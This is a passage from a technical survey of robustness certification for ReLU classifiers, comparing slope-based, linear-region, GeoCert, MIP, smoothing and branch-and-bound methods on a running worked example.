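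The restriction to a ball of radius R matters because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. A slope limit that holds for all inputs has to allow for the sharpest change anywhere. In the running example with the extra neuron that subtracts 10 · ReLU(x − 1.2), the margin at x = 0 is 2. Its slope is never steeper than 1 within distance 1.2, but beyond x = 1.2 the margin falls by 10 per unit. The global limit therefore gives a radius of 2/10 = 0.2. With R = 1.2, the local rule gives 1.2, close to the true robust radius of 1.3. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local limits were up to 8 times smaller than global ones.

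PEC's min(ε, d) differs from this slope rule only in the division. PEC divides the linear bound's value at the unperturbed input by the bound's slope, instead of dividing the true margin there by its steepest slope. In the original running example at ε = 3, PEC with CROWN's lines certifies a radius of 1.5, while the slope rule certifies 2. PEC's radius is smaller because the linear bound is 1 below the true margin at the unperturbed input, and its gentler slope doesn't make up the difference.

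The two methods also prove different sets safe. The slope rule allows for the steepest fall in every direction, so its safe set is a ball. In the example, this is −2 to 2, or 67% of the perturbation ball. The linear bound falls only to the right and proves −3 to 1.5 safe, or 75%. Both proofs are valid, so together they cover −3 to 2, or 83%.

Some slope-based certifiers also discard information about direction. For each input coordinate, Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip computes lower and upper limits on the margin's slope in the ball, then keeps only the larger absolute value. Suppose there is one input, x, the slope lies between −1 and 0.2, and the margin at the original input is 2. Fast-Lip returns a radius of 2, or ε if that is smaller. But when x decreases, the margin falls by at most 0.2 per unit, so the same limits prove the prediction for up to 10 units to the left, or to the edge of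 the ball if that is closer. The running example offers no such gain at ε = 3, because Fast-Lip lets each unstable neuron switch on or off independently, which gives slope limits of −1 and 1.

The norm partly determines which method gives the larger radius. Linear bounds did better in the ℓ∞ measurements reported earlier, but in the ℓ1 norm, Weng and colleagues found an average radius of 5.10 with Fast-Lip and 3.88 with Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. With three layers, Fast-Lin gave the larger radius, 2.60 compared with 2.26 for Fast-Lip. Both methods fall well short of the true radius even on tiny networks. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, the exact average in the ℓ∞ norm was 0.078, compared with 0.031 for Fast-Lin and 0.027 for Fast-Lip.

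Recent work on this family builds the slope limit into the network. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers each have a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a layer can amplify a change in its input. The product of these constants bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so no cap R is needed. If L bounds how much the vector of all class scores can change per unit of input change, then the safe radius in the ℓ2 norm is the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2 · L). Computing this radius takes one ordinary evaluation of the network.

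Working with the scores rather than the margin can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. In the running example, both scores rise with slope 1 beyond x = 1, so L = √2 and the formula gives 2/(√2 · √2) = 1, half of what the margin's slope gives. The product of layer constants is a larger problem, because it is usually far too high for a network not trained to keep it low. On the two-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues obtained an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026 from such a product, about a tenth of Fast-Lip's. With three layers, the product gave 0.00007, less than a hundredth of Fast-Lip's. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore fix the constant in advance and train for large margins.

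### Linear regions around the input

The linear regions of a ReLU network are polytopes, and the certificate in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* uses only the one that contains the original input. It compares the distance d_B from the input to the polytope's boundary with the distance d_D at which the polytope's linear function would change the prediction. If d_B is smaller, it is a safe radius, but the certificate proves nothing about inputs farther away. If d_D is smaller, the nearest counterexample lies inside the polytope and d_D is the exact robust radius.

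In the running example, d_B is the smaller distance, so the radius of 1 is safe but not exact. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 3, the linear function would be 0.5 − x, so d_D would be 0.5 and the method would return the exact answer. The part of the polytope where its linear function is positive is also certified, and it can be much larger than the ball inside it. If the original input were 0.9, the ball would have a radius of only 0.1, but the proof would still cover everything from −1 to 1.

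How often the exact case occurs depends on the training, the dataset and the architecture. Croce and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that pushes polytope boundaries and decision boundaries away from the training images. On German traffic signs, a fully connected network with one hidden layer trained this way had an exact ℓ2 radius for 99.97% of the test images, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. On MNIST, the same kind of network reached only 0.20% with the penalty, and the convolutional networks stayed at or near 0% on all three datasets in this comparison.

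### Growing the ball one region at a time

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, extend the idea to as many polytopes as time allows. Their algorithm, GeoCert, explores outwards from the original input:

1. Take the polytope that contains the original input. Compute the distance from the input to each facet, meaning each flat piece of the boundary, and put the facets in a queue with the nearest first. Places where the prediction changes count as facets too.
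2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue. If the prediction changes there, stop and return its distance, which is the true robust radius.
3. Otherwise cross the facet, add the facets of the polytope on the other side to the queue, and go back to the second step.

Any path out of the explored polytopes has to cross a facet in the queue, so no counterexample can be nearer than the nearest facet in the queue. The distance to that facet is therefore a valid certified radius throughout the search, and it never decreases.

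Stopping GeoCert early can leave a certified subset much larger than the ball it reports. In the running example, the search starts with facets at −1 and 1 and a certified radius of 1. It first crosses x = 1 into a region where the margin is always 1 and which has no other facets. If the user stops the search here, the radius is still 1 because the facet at −1 remains in the queue, but the explored polytopes already prove the prediction for every x above −1. If the search continues, it crosses x = −1 into a region where the margin is always 3. The queue is then empty, which proves the network robust at every ε.

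Jordan and colleagues speed up the search with a slope limit L on the margin. They order the facets by distance plus g/L, where g is the margin on the facet. From there, an attacker would need to move at least g/L farther to bring the margin down to 0. (With several rivals, they use the smallest quotient.) In the running example, the facet at x = 1 ranks at 1 + 1/1 = 2 and the facet at x = −1 at 1 + 3/1 = 4. The certified radius starts at 2, the value that Fast-Lip gives, and the search can only increase it.

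GeoCert was tested on fully connected networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, using 128 images per network. Fast-Lip took about 0.01 seconds per image, while GeoCert and mixed-integer programming ran until they found the exact radius.

| Hidden neurons | Norm | Average radius, Fast-Lip | Average exact radius | Seconds, GeoCert | Seconds, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
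| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 70 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 40 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 | 5.8 |

GeoCert was slower in every row, so its main advantage is the radius it can return before it finishes. In a second experiment, on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither exact method could finish within 300 seconds. For the five images that Jordan and colleagues list, GeoCert's radius was 3% to 28% larger than Fast-Lip's, and it was always larger than the one from mixed-integer programming. The comparison with mixed-integer programming is less clear because that solver tested only the budgets 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and every result of 1.0 or 2.0 could reflect these coarse steps as much as the solver's speed. All these networks are tiny by current standards, and without the slope limit GeoCert must visit every polytope that the safe ball touches.

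Exact distances also show how much attacks can overstate robustness. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the nearest counterexample in the ℓ2 norm, but the distances GeoCert found were on average 31.6% smaller than the attack's. On the traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues found that the attack overshot the exact distance by at least 10% on 2,330 of 12,596 images.

### Mixed-integer programming stopped early

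Mixed-integer programming (MIP) describes the network with linear constraints and some variables that may only be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with input y between l and u and output z, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give the standard encoding, with one binary variable a:

z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the constraints force z = 0, and if a = 1, they force z = y. A solver can then minimise the margin over a fixed ball. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program with a lower minimum. In the running example at ε = 3, that minimum is 1/3, so the solver proves the whole ball without trying any neuron states.

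The solver can also minimise the distance to a counterexample, which is more informative when time runs out. A MIP solver tracks the distance to the closest counterexample found so far, which the true robust radius cannot exceed, and a lower bound on the distance to any counterexample, which is a certified radius. The encoding needs the bounds l and u, which hold only inside some outer ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed that ball's radius. If the solver shows that the outer ball contains no counterexample, it has certified the entire outer ball.

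In the example with the constant 1.5 and an outer ball of radius 3, the solver's lower bound is 0 before it fixes any neuron's state, because the relaxed constraints allow a false counterexample at x = 0. If the solver has also tried x = 1, where the network errs, a user who stops it at this point learns only that the true radius is between 0 and 1. The solver next considers the two states of ReLU(x + 1) separately. No counterexample exists with the neuron off, and none is nearer than 0.5 with it on, so the lower bound rises to 0.5, which is the true radius.

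If a solver that minimises the margin at a fixed ε stops early with a negative lower bound and no counterexample, its verdict is "undecided". The cases it has already ruled out cover part of the ball, as in branch-and-bound verifiers, but the verdict alone does not include them.

Undecided results are still common. Liao and colleagues tested a full MIP encoding on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.026 and a limit of 10,000 seconds. After attacks, up to 90% of the images could still be robust, but MIP proved 40% robust, the same share that α,β-CROWN proved with a limit of 2,000 seconds. About half the images stayed undecided. Liao and colleagues propose a hybrid that runs α,β-CROWN briefly and then solves many small problems in which only a few important neurons have binary variables. It reduced the undecided share on their hard networks from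 20–58% to 8–15%.

How a network is trained matters at least as much as the solver. Croce and colleagues gave the solver up to 120 seconds per image to check 1,000 images on an ordinarily trained convolutional network. It took almost 2,000 minutes, reaching the limit on nearly every image, and certified at most 1% of the 1,000. After they trained the network with their penalty, the same check took between 35 and 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

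### A probable radius for a different classifier

Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a new classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. If the correct class wins a single noisy vote with probability p above 1/2, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

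σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula covers the worst case, in which the network's errors begin at a flat boundary. Moving the input straight towards that boundary by r lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 until r reaches the stated radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower bound on it from samples. Li and colleagues class such methods as probabilistic because they have a small, chosen probability of accepting an input that is not robust. Lowering that probability requires more samples. In the running example, the network is right everywhere, so every vote is correct. With 1,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 votes, the radius is only 3.81σ, although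 the true robust radius is infinite. If the votes do not establish a majority with the chosen confidence, the certifier returns no radius.

A smoothing radius gives no certified subset of the ball for the original network. Suppose that network errs only between x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, and the original input is 0. With σ = 1, about 3.9% of the noisy copies land in that interval, so p is about 0.961 and the radius is about 1.76. The smoothed classifier is constant within that distance, but an attacker can still fool the original network with x = 0.15.

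Smoothing remains attractive because it treats the network as a black box and works at sizes where deterministic certifiers fail. In Li and colleagues' survey, only smoothing methods scaled to ImageNet, a collection of large photographs. According to Brau and colleagues, smoothing's two main drawbacks are the computation the votes require and a guarantee that is only probabilistic.

### The families compared

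The last column shows what each method proves about the original running example when the user asks about ε = 3.

| Method | Output without a full proof | What its internal values can add | Proved at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | "undecided" | a half-space for each rival | −3 to 1.5, if the user keeps the linear bound |
| Fast-Lin, KW | "undecided" | a half-space for each rival | −3 to 2, if the user keeps the linear bound |
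| Interval bounds | "undecided" | neuron bounds, from which a backward pass can build linear bounds | nothing |
| Fast-Lip | a radius | separate slope limits for each direction | −2 to 2 |
| Known Lipschitz constant for all scores | a radius | nothing beyond the ball | −1 to 1 |
| Single linear region | a radius, sometimes exact | the whole polytope | −1 to 1 |
| GeoCert | a radius that grows with time | all explored polytopes | −1 to 1 at the start, everything at the end |
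| MIP, minimising distance | a certified radius and the nearest counterexample so far | the cases already ruled out | everything |
| Randomized smoothing | a probable radius for the smoothed classifier | nothing about the original network | nothing about the original network |

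## Searching for the largest budget a one-pass certifier can prove

CROWN and Fast-Lin check one budget at a time, so the result depends on the budget the user picks. In the running example, CROWN's lines fail at ε = 3 but prove every budget below 2. A user who doesn't know this in advance has to search, running the certifier once for each budget tried.

### What the search looks for

The goal is to find the largest certifiable budget, which is the peak of the certified radius min(ε, d). Liu and colleagues call it the optimal value of ε. Weng and colleagues define it by finding, for each rival, the largest ε at which the lower bound on the margin over that rival stays positive, and then taking the smallest of these values. It has no simple formula because ε affects the bounds on every neuron.

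The largest budget a one-pass certifier can prove is a lower bound on the true robust radius, and the distance to the nearest counterexample an attack has found is an upper bound. Weng and colleagues measured all three on an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons, using the ℓ∞ norm and one randomly chosen rival class for each of 100 images. On average, the largest budget Fast-Lin could prove was 0.023, the exact radius was 0.068, and Carlini and Wagner's attack found counterexamples at a distance of 0.081.

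Exact solving was infeasible for the network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The attack's average was 0.148 and Fast-Lin's was 0.022, so the average true radius could lie anywhere between the two. A finer search with Fast-Lin would not narrow that gap, because 0.022 is already the largest average radius its bounds can prove.

### Binary search and Newton's method

Fast-Lin and CROWN use binary search. It keeps a lower end that the certifier has proved and an upper end that it presumably cannot prove. Each step tests the midpoint. A success raises the lower end to the midpoint, and a failure brings the upper end down to it. The interval halves every time, so reaching a tolerance τ from a starting interval [a, b] takes

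⌈log₂((b − a)/τ)⌉ tests,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. From [0, 0.4] with a tolerance of 0.0001, that is 12 tests.

KW uses Newton's method. In its simplest form, this method treats the minimum of the linear bound as a function m(ε) and looks for the budget at which m reaches 0. From the current budget it follows the tangent of m down to 0:

new ε = ε − m(ε)/m′(ε).

With the bounds that KW and Fast-Lin share, the running example has m(ε) = 1 + 1/(2ε) − ε/2 for every ε above 1. Starting from ε = 3, the first Newton step gives 2.4 and the second gives 2.414, which agrees with the exact answer of 1 + √2 to three decimal places. Binary search from [0, 6] would need 13 tests to guarantee an error below 0.001.

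However, each Newton step takes more computation than a plain test because it also needs the derivative m′, which depends on ε through every layer. Liu and colleagues describe KW's search as a computationally demanding second-order method. On a real network, m also has kinks where neurons become unstable or the most dangerous rival changes. Near a kink the tangent can give the wrong budget, so the user still has to confirm the final budget with an ordinary run.

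### Using the partial radius

A failed test in ordinary binary search lowers the upper end and does nothing else. With PEC, the same test may also return a positive radius d, which can raise the lower end. Liu and colleagues turn this into the following search:

1. Set the lower end to 0 and the upper end to a perturbation large enough for a person to notice.
2. Run PEC at the midpoint t and obtain the certified radius r = min(t, d).
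3. If r is above the lower end, raise the lower end to r.
4. If r is below t, lower the upper end to t.
5. Repeat the last three steps until the interval is shorter than the tolerance.

With a yes-or-no certifier, r can only be t or 0, and this procedure is ordinary binary search. The table compares the two searches on the running example, using CROWN's lines and starting from [0, 6].

| Test | Ordinary search: budget and result | Interval | PEC: budget and radius | Interval |
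|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, fails | [0, 3] | 3, radius 1.5 | [1.5, 3] |
| 2 | 1.5, succeeds | [1.5, 3] | 2.25, radius 1.904 | [1.904, 2.25] |
| 3 | 2.25, fails | [1.5, 2.25] | 2.077, radius 1.973 | [1.973, 2.077] |
| 4 | 1.875, succeeds | [1.875, 2.25] | | |
| 5 | 2.063, fails | [1.875, 2.063] | | |
| 6 | 1.969, succeeds | [1.969, 2.063] | | |

PEC's search reaches an interval of width 0.10 in three tests, while ordinary search needs six to reach 0.09. Just above the peak, d falls by about a third of a unit for each unit of ε. A failed test slightly above 2 therefore yields a radius only a third as far below 2, and each test shrinks the interval to about a third of its width instead of half. Both searches converge to 2 even though the network is robust at every budget, so PEC saves time but does not prove a larger radius.

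Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns the midpoint of the last interval, which is a good estimate of the peak but not a certified radius. After three tests in the example, the midpoint is 2.025, a budget at which CROWN's lines fail. A user who needs a guarantee should report the lower end, 1.973.

The distance d can also replace Newton's step with little computation. If the linear bound did not change with ε, its minimum would fall by ‖U_i‖_q per unit of ε, and the tangent would reach 0 exactly at d. After a successful test at ε, a search can therefore use d to choose the next, larger budget to test, although d proves nothing beyond ε. At ε = 1 in the example, d is 2, which happens to be the peak. The published search does not use d this way and always tests the midpoint.

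### Measured savings

Liu and colleagues counted the tests for three networks, each trained in seven ways. They do not state the tolerance, but 0.0001 reproduces all their counts for ordinary search. The PEC column gives the lowest and highest averages among the seven training methods.

| Network | Norm | Starting interval | Tests, ordinary search | Tests, PEC | Mean saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
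| MNIST, fully connected | ℓ∞ | [0, 0.4] | 12 | 7.68 to 10.77 | 24% |
| MNIST, convolutional | ℓ∞ | [0, 0.4] | 12 | 10.56 to 11.74 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ℓ∞ | [0, 0.1] | 10 | 8.05 to 9.33 | 13% |
| MNIST, fully connected | ℓ2 | [0, 1.2] | 14 | 5.86 to 11.47 | 36% |
| MNIST, convolutional | ℓ2 | [0, 1.2] | 14 | 8.52 to 13.76 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ℓ2 | [0, 0.4] | 12 | 9.05 to 11.73 | 13% |

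PEC adds almost no time to a run, so doing fewer tests also saves time. The largest saving, 58%, came from a fully connected network that Croce and colleagues had trained with their penalty.

PEC has no advantage when a test succeeds, or when a test fails and the linear bound is already negative at the original input. The second case probably explains the small savings on the convolutional networks, since they have more layers and their bounds loosen faster once the budget passes the peak.

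A better starting interval can save as many tests as PEC. On the MNIST convolutional network in the ℓ∞ norm, PEC saves 0.8 tests on average, while halving the starting interval saves ordinary search one test. An attack can lower the interval's upper end, because a counterexample at distance r rules out a proof for any budget of r or more. The attack also takes time, but many users run one anyway, and PEC can start from the same smaller interval.

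Running the search on every test image gives a distribution of largest certifiable budgets. Liu and colleagues plot these distributions for CIFAR-10 networks and read the certified accuracy at 2/255 as the share of images above that value. Their training method concentrates the budgets just above the target. KW training leaves more images with budgets far above the target, which they take as a sign that it restricts the network too much.

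### A larger budget can succeed where a smaller one failed

Binary search is reliable only if a certifier that fails at one budget also fails at every larger one. That would follow if d always fell as ε grew, but in the running example d rises at first. With the parallel lines that Liu and colleagues use, it rises from 2 at ε = 1 to 2.5 at ε = 2, which contradicts their unproven claim that d always falls.

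The rise is not a problem here. A test succeeds when d is greater than ε, so the search works as long as d drops below ε once and stays there. With CROWN's lines, the minimum of the linear bound is 2 − ε at every budget up to 5 and beyond, so it changes sign only at ε = 2.

Binary search works with CROWN's lines on any network with one hidden layer, as long as the certifier does not trim the ball to the pixel limits. Each neuron's interval [l, u] is then centred on its value at the original input. Whether u is at least |l| depends only on the sign of that value, so CROWN keeps the same lower slope as ε grows. A larger budget can therefore only loosen the lines, so if certification fails at one budget, it fails at every larger one.

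From the second hidden layer on, the centre of the interval can move with ε, and CROWN may switch a lower slope from 0 to 1. Consider a different network with one input x, an original value of 0 and a first-layer neuron h = ReLU(x − 0.5). The correct class has the score 1.5 + ReLU(2h − 1) and its rival has the score 2h, so the margin is

1.5 − 2h + ReLU(2h − 1).

A second neuron in the second layer passes h on unchanged, since h is never negative. The margin never drops below 0.5, so the network is robust at every ε.

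For ε above 1, the input of ReLU(2h − 1) ranges from l = −1 to u = 2ε − 2. While ε is below 1.5, u is smaller than |l| and CROWN replaces this ReLU with 0. That leaves 1.5 − 2h, whose lowest value in the ball is 2.5 − 2ε. Once ε reaches 1.5, CROWN uses slope 1 and replaces the ReLU with 2h − 1. The h terms then cancel, and the bound is 0.5 everywhere.

| Budget | Minimum of the linear bound | Result |
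|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.1 | proved |
| 1.3 | −0.1 | undecided |
| 1.4 | −0.3 | undecided |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | proved |
| 6 | 0.5 | proved |

CROWN proves every budget below 1.25, none from 1.25 up to 1.5, and every budget from 1.5 on. The result of a binary search therefore depends on its starting interval. Starting from [0, 6], it first tests 3, succeeds, and continues upwards to 6. Starting from [0, 2.6], it first tests 1.3, fails, and ends near 1.25 without testing any budget above 1.3. PEC's search also misses the larger provable budgets, because its partial radius at 1.3 is only 1.14.

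Every certified radius from such a search is sound, because a successful test proves the ball it tested and the lemma covers every partial radius. The upper end of the interval is not a proven limit, since it only marks a budget at which the certifier failed. In the example, a budget of 1.24 is safe, but 1.25 is not the largest budget CROWN can prove. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the search misses a larger provable budget on trained networks. A few extra tests above the final upper end would catch some of these cases, with one certifier run per test.

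Running a second certifier also helps. Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, proves every budget below 1.5 in this network but none at or above 1.5, so the two methods together prove every budget.

### Raising the peak with tighter bounds

No search can go past the peak, but a tighter linear bound moves it. In the running example, the peak is at 2 with CROWN's lines and at 2.41 with Fast-Lin's. A free choice of the lower slope s for ReLU(x − 1) does better. The linear bound is then 2 − ε + s(ε − 1) at the right end of the ball and 3 − s(ε + 1) at the left end, and both are positive when

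(ε − 2)/(ε − 1) < s < 3/(ε + 1).

Such an s exists for every ε between 1 and 2 + √3, so the peak moves to about 3.73. The peak is still finite even with the best slope, although the true robust radius is infinite.

Linear programming makes this kind of improvement on larger networks, but it is slow. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues found that it raised the average largest budget in the ℓ∞ norm from 0.0308 with Fast-Lin to 0.0339, while the time per image rose from 0.16 to 20.8 seconds. In the ℓ2 norm, the average rose from 0.633 to 0.752 and the time from 0.13 to 195 seconds.

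Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, tighten the neuron intervals instead of the slopes. In deep networks, the bounds l and u for later layers are computed from loose bounds for earlier ones, so the errors accumulate. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the ball and uses the smallest and largest value that reaches each neuron as l and u when it computes the linear bounds. The running example would gain almost nothing, because its neuron intervals are already exact.

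Bounds built on sampled intervals are not certain to hold. A sampled interval can be too narrow but never too wide, so a line built on it may cross the ReLU at inputs that the sample missed. The basic guarantee of PT-LiRPA comes from a statistical result by Wilks. If the sample has at least ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) inputs, then with probability ψ the interval is correct on at least a share R of the ball. For R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, a guarantee for one neuron requires about 4,600 samples, and a guarantee for the whole network requires more.

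An attacker can still choose an input from the remaining 0.1%, which contains the extreme values. For example, the value of a neuron that adds up 784 pixels with weights of 1 can change by up to 784ε in either direction over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. But random pixel changes mostly cancel, so the change in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 16ε, and a sample of 10,000 images will rarely include a change of more than 75ε.

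Marzari and colleagues therefore add a second guarantee that covers every input in the ball. They widen each interval by a correction calculated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. If each end of an interval is wrong with probability at most p, all m neurons have correct intervals with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and 99% confidence, p can be at most 0.000005. The correction assumes that the sampled values follow a certain type of distribution near their extremes. This assumption suits smooth activation functions. For ReLU networks, they first split the unstable neurons into their two states.

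The worked example in the PT-LiRPA paper uses a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. The true minimum of its output over the ball is −33. Interval bounds give −56, and CROWN-style bounds with all free lower slopes set to 0 give −42. PT-LiRPA gives −34.4 with the sampled intervals and −34.9 with the corrected ones. The corrected interval for the first neuron ends at 6.99, but the neuron reaches 7 at a corner of the ball, so the interval is slightly too narrow. The final bound is still valid in this case.

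On MNIST and CIFAR networks, Marzari and colleagues report budgets, certified with at least 99% confidence, that are up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. That figure compares budgets that are probably safe with budgets that are proved safe. Their budgets are also up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those from two earlier probabilistic methods, one of which is randomized smoothing.

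## Splitting the ball and proving what is left

Better lines raise the largest budget that one pass can prove, but in the running example even the best slope fails beyond about 3.73. A verifier can prove more by running the same certifier on smaller sets of inputs. On a smaller set, each neuron's interval [l, u] is narrower, so fewer neurons are unstable, and the lines around the remaining unstable ones lie closer to the ReLU.

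### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers usually organise these runs by branch and bound. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives this procedure for a box-shaped set of inputs, such as an ℓ∞ ball:

1. Put the whole box on a list of unproved pieces.
2. Take a piece off the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over it.
3. If the bound is positive, drop the piece.
4. Otherwise, split the piece in two and put both halves on the list.
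5. Repeat from the second step until the list is empty or time runs out.

Every dropped piece is added to the certified subset. When the list is empty, the subset is the whole ball. α,β-CROWN also runs attacks on the pieces as it goes, because a counterexample may be easier to find in a small piece than in the whole ball.

In the running example at ε = 3, the first pass fails on [−3, 3], so the verifier splits the interval at 0. On [−3, 0], ReLU(x − 1) is always off and the linear bound is 2 − x/3, which is at least 2. On [0, 3], ReLU(x + 1) is always on. The input of ReLU(x − 1) ranges from −1 to 2, so CROWN bounds it below by the line of slope 1. The x terms then cancel and the bound is 1. The verifier has now proved both halves, and therefore the whole ball, in three passes including the failed first one.

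If the constant is 1.5 instead of 3, the verifier can still prove the left half, but the bound on the right half is −0.5. The verifier then splits the right half at 1.5. On [1.5, 3] both neurons are active and the margin is exactly −0.5, so every input there is a counterexample.

### Splitting the input or splitting a neuron

Input splitting cuts the box along one coordinate. The simplest rule is to halve the longest edge. α,β-CROWN more often picks the coordinate with the largest product of edge length and absolute coefficient in the linear bound, since the bound varies most in that direction. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

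Input splitting works well with a handful of coordinates but badly with hundreds. Halving each of 784 pixel ranges once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10²³⁶. A single cut also tightens the bounds very little. If a neuron sums 784 pixels with weights of 1, its interval is 1,568ε wide, and halving one pixel's range narrows it to 1,567ε.

ReLU splitting instead divides the inputs by the sign of one neuron's pre-activation, so the neuron is on in one piece and off in the other. The neuron is exactly linear in each piece, however many pixels feed into it. Splitting on U unstable neurons gives at most 2ᵁ pieces. Because this limit does not depend directly on the input dimension, verifiers usually prefer ReLU splitting for image classifiers. Input splitting suits controllers and other networks with few inputs, where a few cuts can stabilise many neurons at once.

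The pieces in ReLU splitting are no longer boxes, so the certifier has to add the neuron's sign as a constraint. Suppose it splits the running example at ε = 3 on the sign of x − 1 and keeps the other neuron's line from the first pass. The linear bound is 1 − (2/3)x when ReLU(x − 1) is off and x/3 when it is on. Over the whole interval [−3, 3], both bounds have a minimum of −1. But the first only has to hold for x ≤ 1 and the second for x ≥ 1, and neither drops below 1/3 on those ranges, so the whole ball is safe.

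A multiplier β ≥ 0 brings the constraint x ≤ 1 into the bound. On the piece where x ≤ 1, the term x − 1 is zero or negative, so adding β(x − 1) to a lower bound never raises it, and the sum is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 2/3, the bound 1 − (2/3)x becomes the constant 1/3, which is positive on the entire interval.

The choice of neuron matters too. If the verifier splits on the sign of x + 1 and keeps the lower line 0 for the other neuron, the piece with x + 1 ≥ 0 gets the bound 2 − x. This is −1 at x = 3, so the piece needs another split.

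In a deeper layer, a neuron's input is a nonlinear function of the image, so the verifier replaces the sign condition with a linear constraint that every image in the piece satisfies. Some images outside the piece may also satisfy the constraint, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

### Cutting away the part already proved

Clip-and-Verify, the method by Zhou and colleagues that removes the proved part of a piece, changes the input-splitting procedure as follows:

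1. Compute the linear bound on the margin over a box, and drop the box if the minimum is positive.
2. Otherwise, halve the box. The linear bound still holds in both halves, so each half inherits it.
3. In each half, cut away the half-space where the bound is positive, and shrink the half to the smallest box that contains the rest. If nothing is left, drop the half.
4. Compute tighter neuron intervals and a new linear bound on each remaining box, and repeat.

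This finishes the running example in two passes. At ε = 3, the first pass gives 1 − (2/3)x, which is positive for x < 1.5. This proves the half [−3, 0] without a separate pass and shrinks the half [0, 3] to [1.5, 3]. On that interval, x + 1 lies in [2.5, 4] and x − 1 in [0.5, 2], so both neurons are active and the margin is exactly 1. The second pass returns this value, which proves the rest of the ball.

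Two passes are also enough at ε = 4. The first bound, 1/2 − (5/8)x, is positive for x below 0.8, so only [0.8, 4] remains to be proved. On that interval, the input of ReLU(x − 1) ranges from −0.2 to 3. The neuron is still unstable, but CROWN uses slope 1 because 3 is larger than 0.2, and the bound is again 1. The same steps work for every budget between 2 and 5. Above 5, some of the left half remains after the cut, but one pass on each half completes the proof. Three passes are therefore enough for any larger budget, so a finite peak no longer limits what the verifier can prove for this network.

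The shrinking step, which Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping, needs only simple arithmetic. For each coordinate, the verifier sets all the other coordinates to the values that make the linear bound lowest, then works out how far this coordinate must move before the bound drops to 0. For the earlier two-dimensional bound 1 − x₁ − x₂ on the square from −1 to 1, the unproved inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0. The same holds for x₂, so the square shrinks to its upper right quarter. Half of that quarter is already proved, but keeping it makes the remaining set a box, which takes little computation to bound.

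In high dimensions, relaxed clipping with the output bound often removes nothing. Suppose the bound has n coefficients of equal size. The other n − 1 coordinates can then usually bring the bound down to 0 whatever value the last one takes, so no edge of the box gets shorter. The box shrinks only if the distance from the centre to the hyperplane exceeds (1 − 2/n) times the budget. Any positive distance is enough with two coordinates, but with 784 the distance must exceed 99.7% of the budget. The smallest box around the unproved remainder can therefore be the whole ball even when the linear bound has proved far more than half of it.

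Complete clipping avoids this loss by using the exact cut. It recomputes a neuron's bounds over only the inputs in the box that satisfy the constraint, again by adding β times the constraint. For one constraint, the best β is either 0 or a value at which one of the combined coefficients becomes 0, so the verifier can find it exactly by sorting these values in O(n log n) time. For several constraints, the verifier improves one multiplier at a time, and it can stop early because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this calculation, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

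Their worked example shows the difference between the two kinds of clipping, this time after a ReLU split. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7),

and the task is to prove that f is never negative when x₁ lies in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. A single pass gives a lower bound of −19/6. The verifier then considers the inputs that switch the first neuron off. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box for this piece to [−1, 1] × [5/7, 1]. The upper end of the first neuron's interval drops from 22 to 2, and that of the second from 5 to about −2.7. The second neuron is therefore off throughout the piece, but the bound is still only −2, because the first neuron appears able to switch on. Complete clipping lowers the first neuron's upper end to its true value of 0. Both neurons are then off, so f is exactly 0 and the piece is proved.

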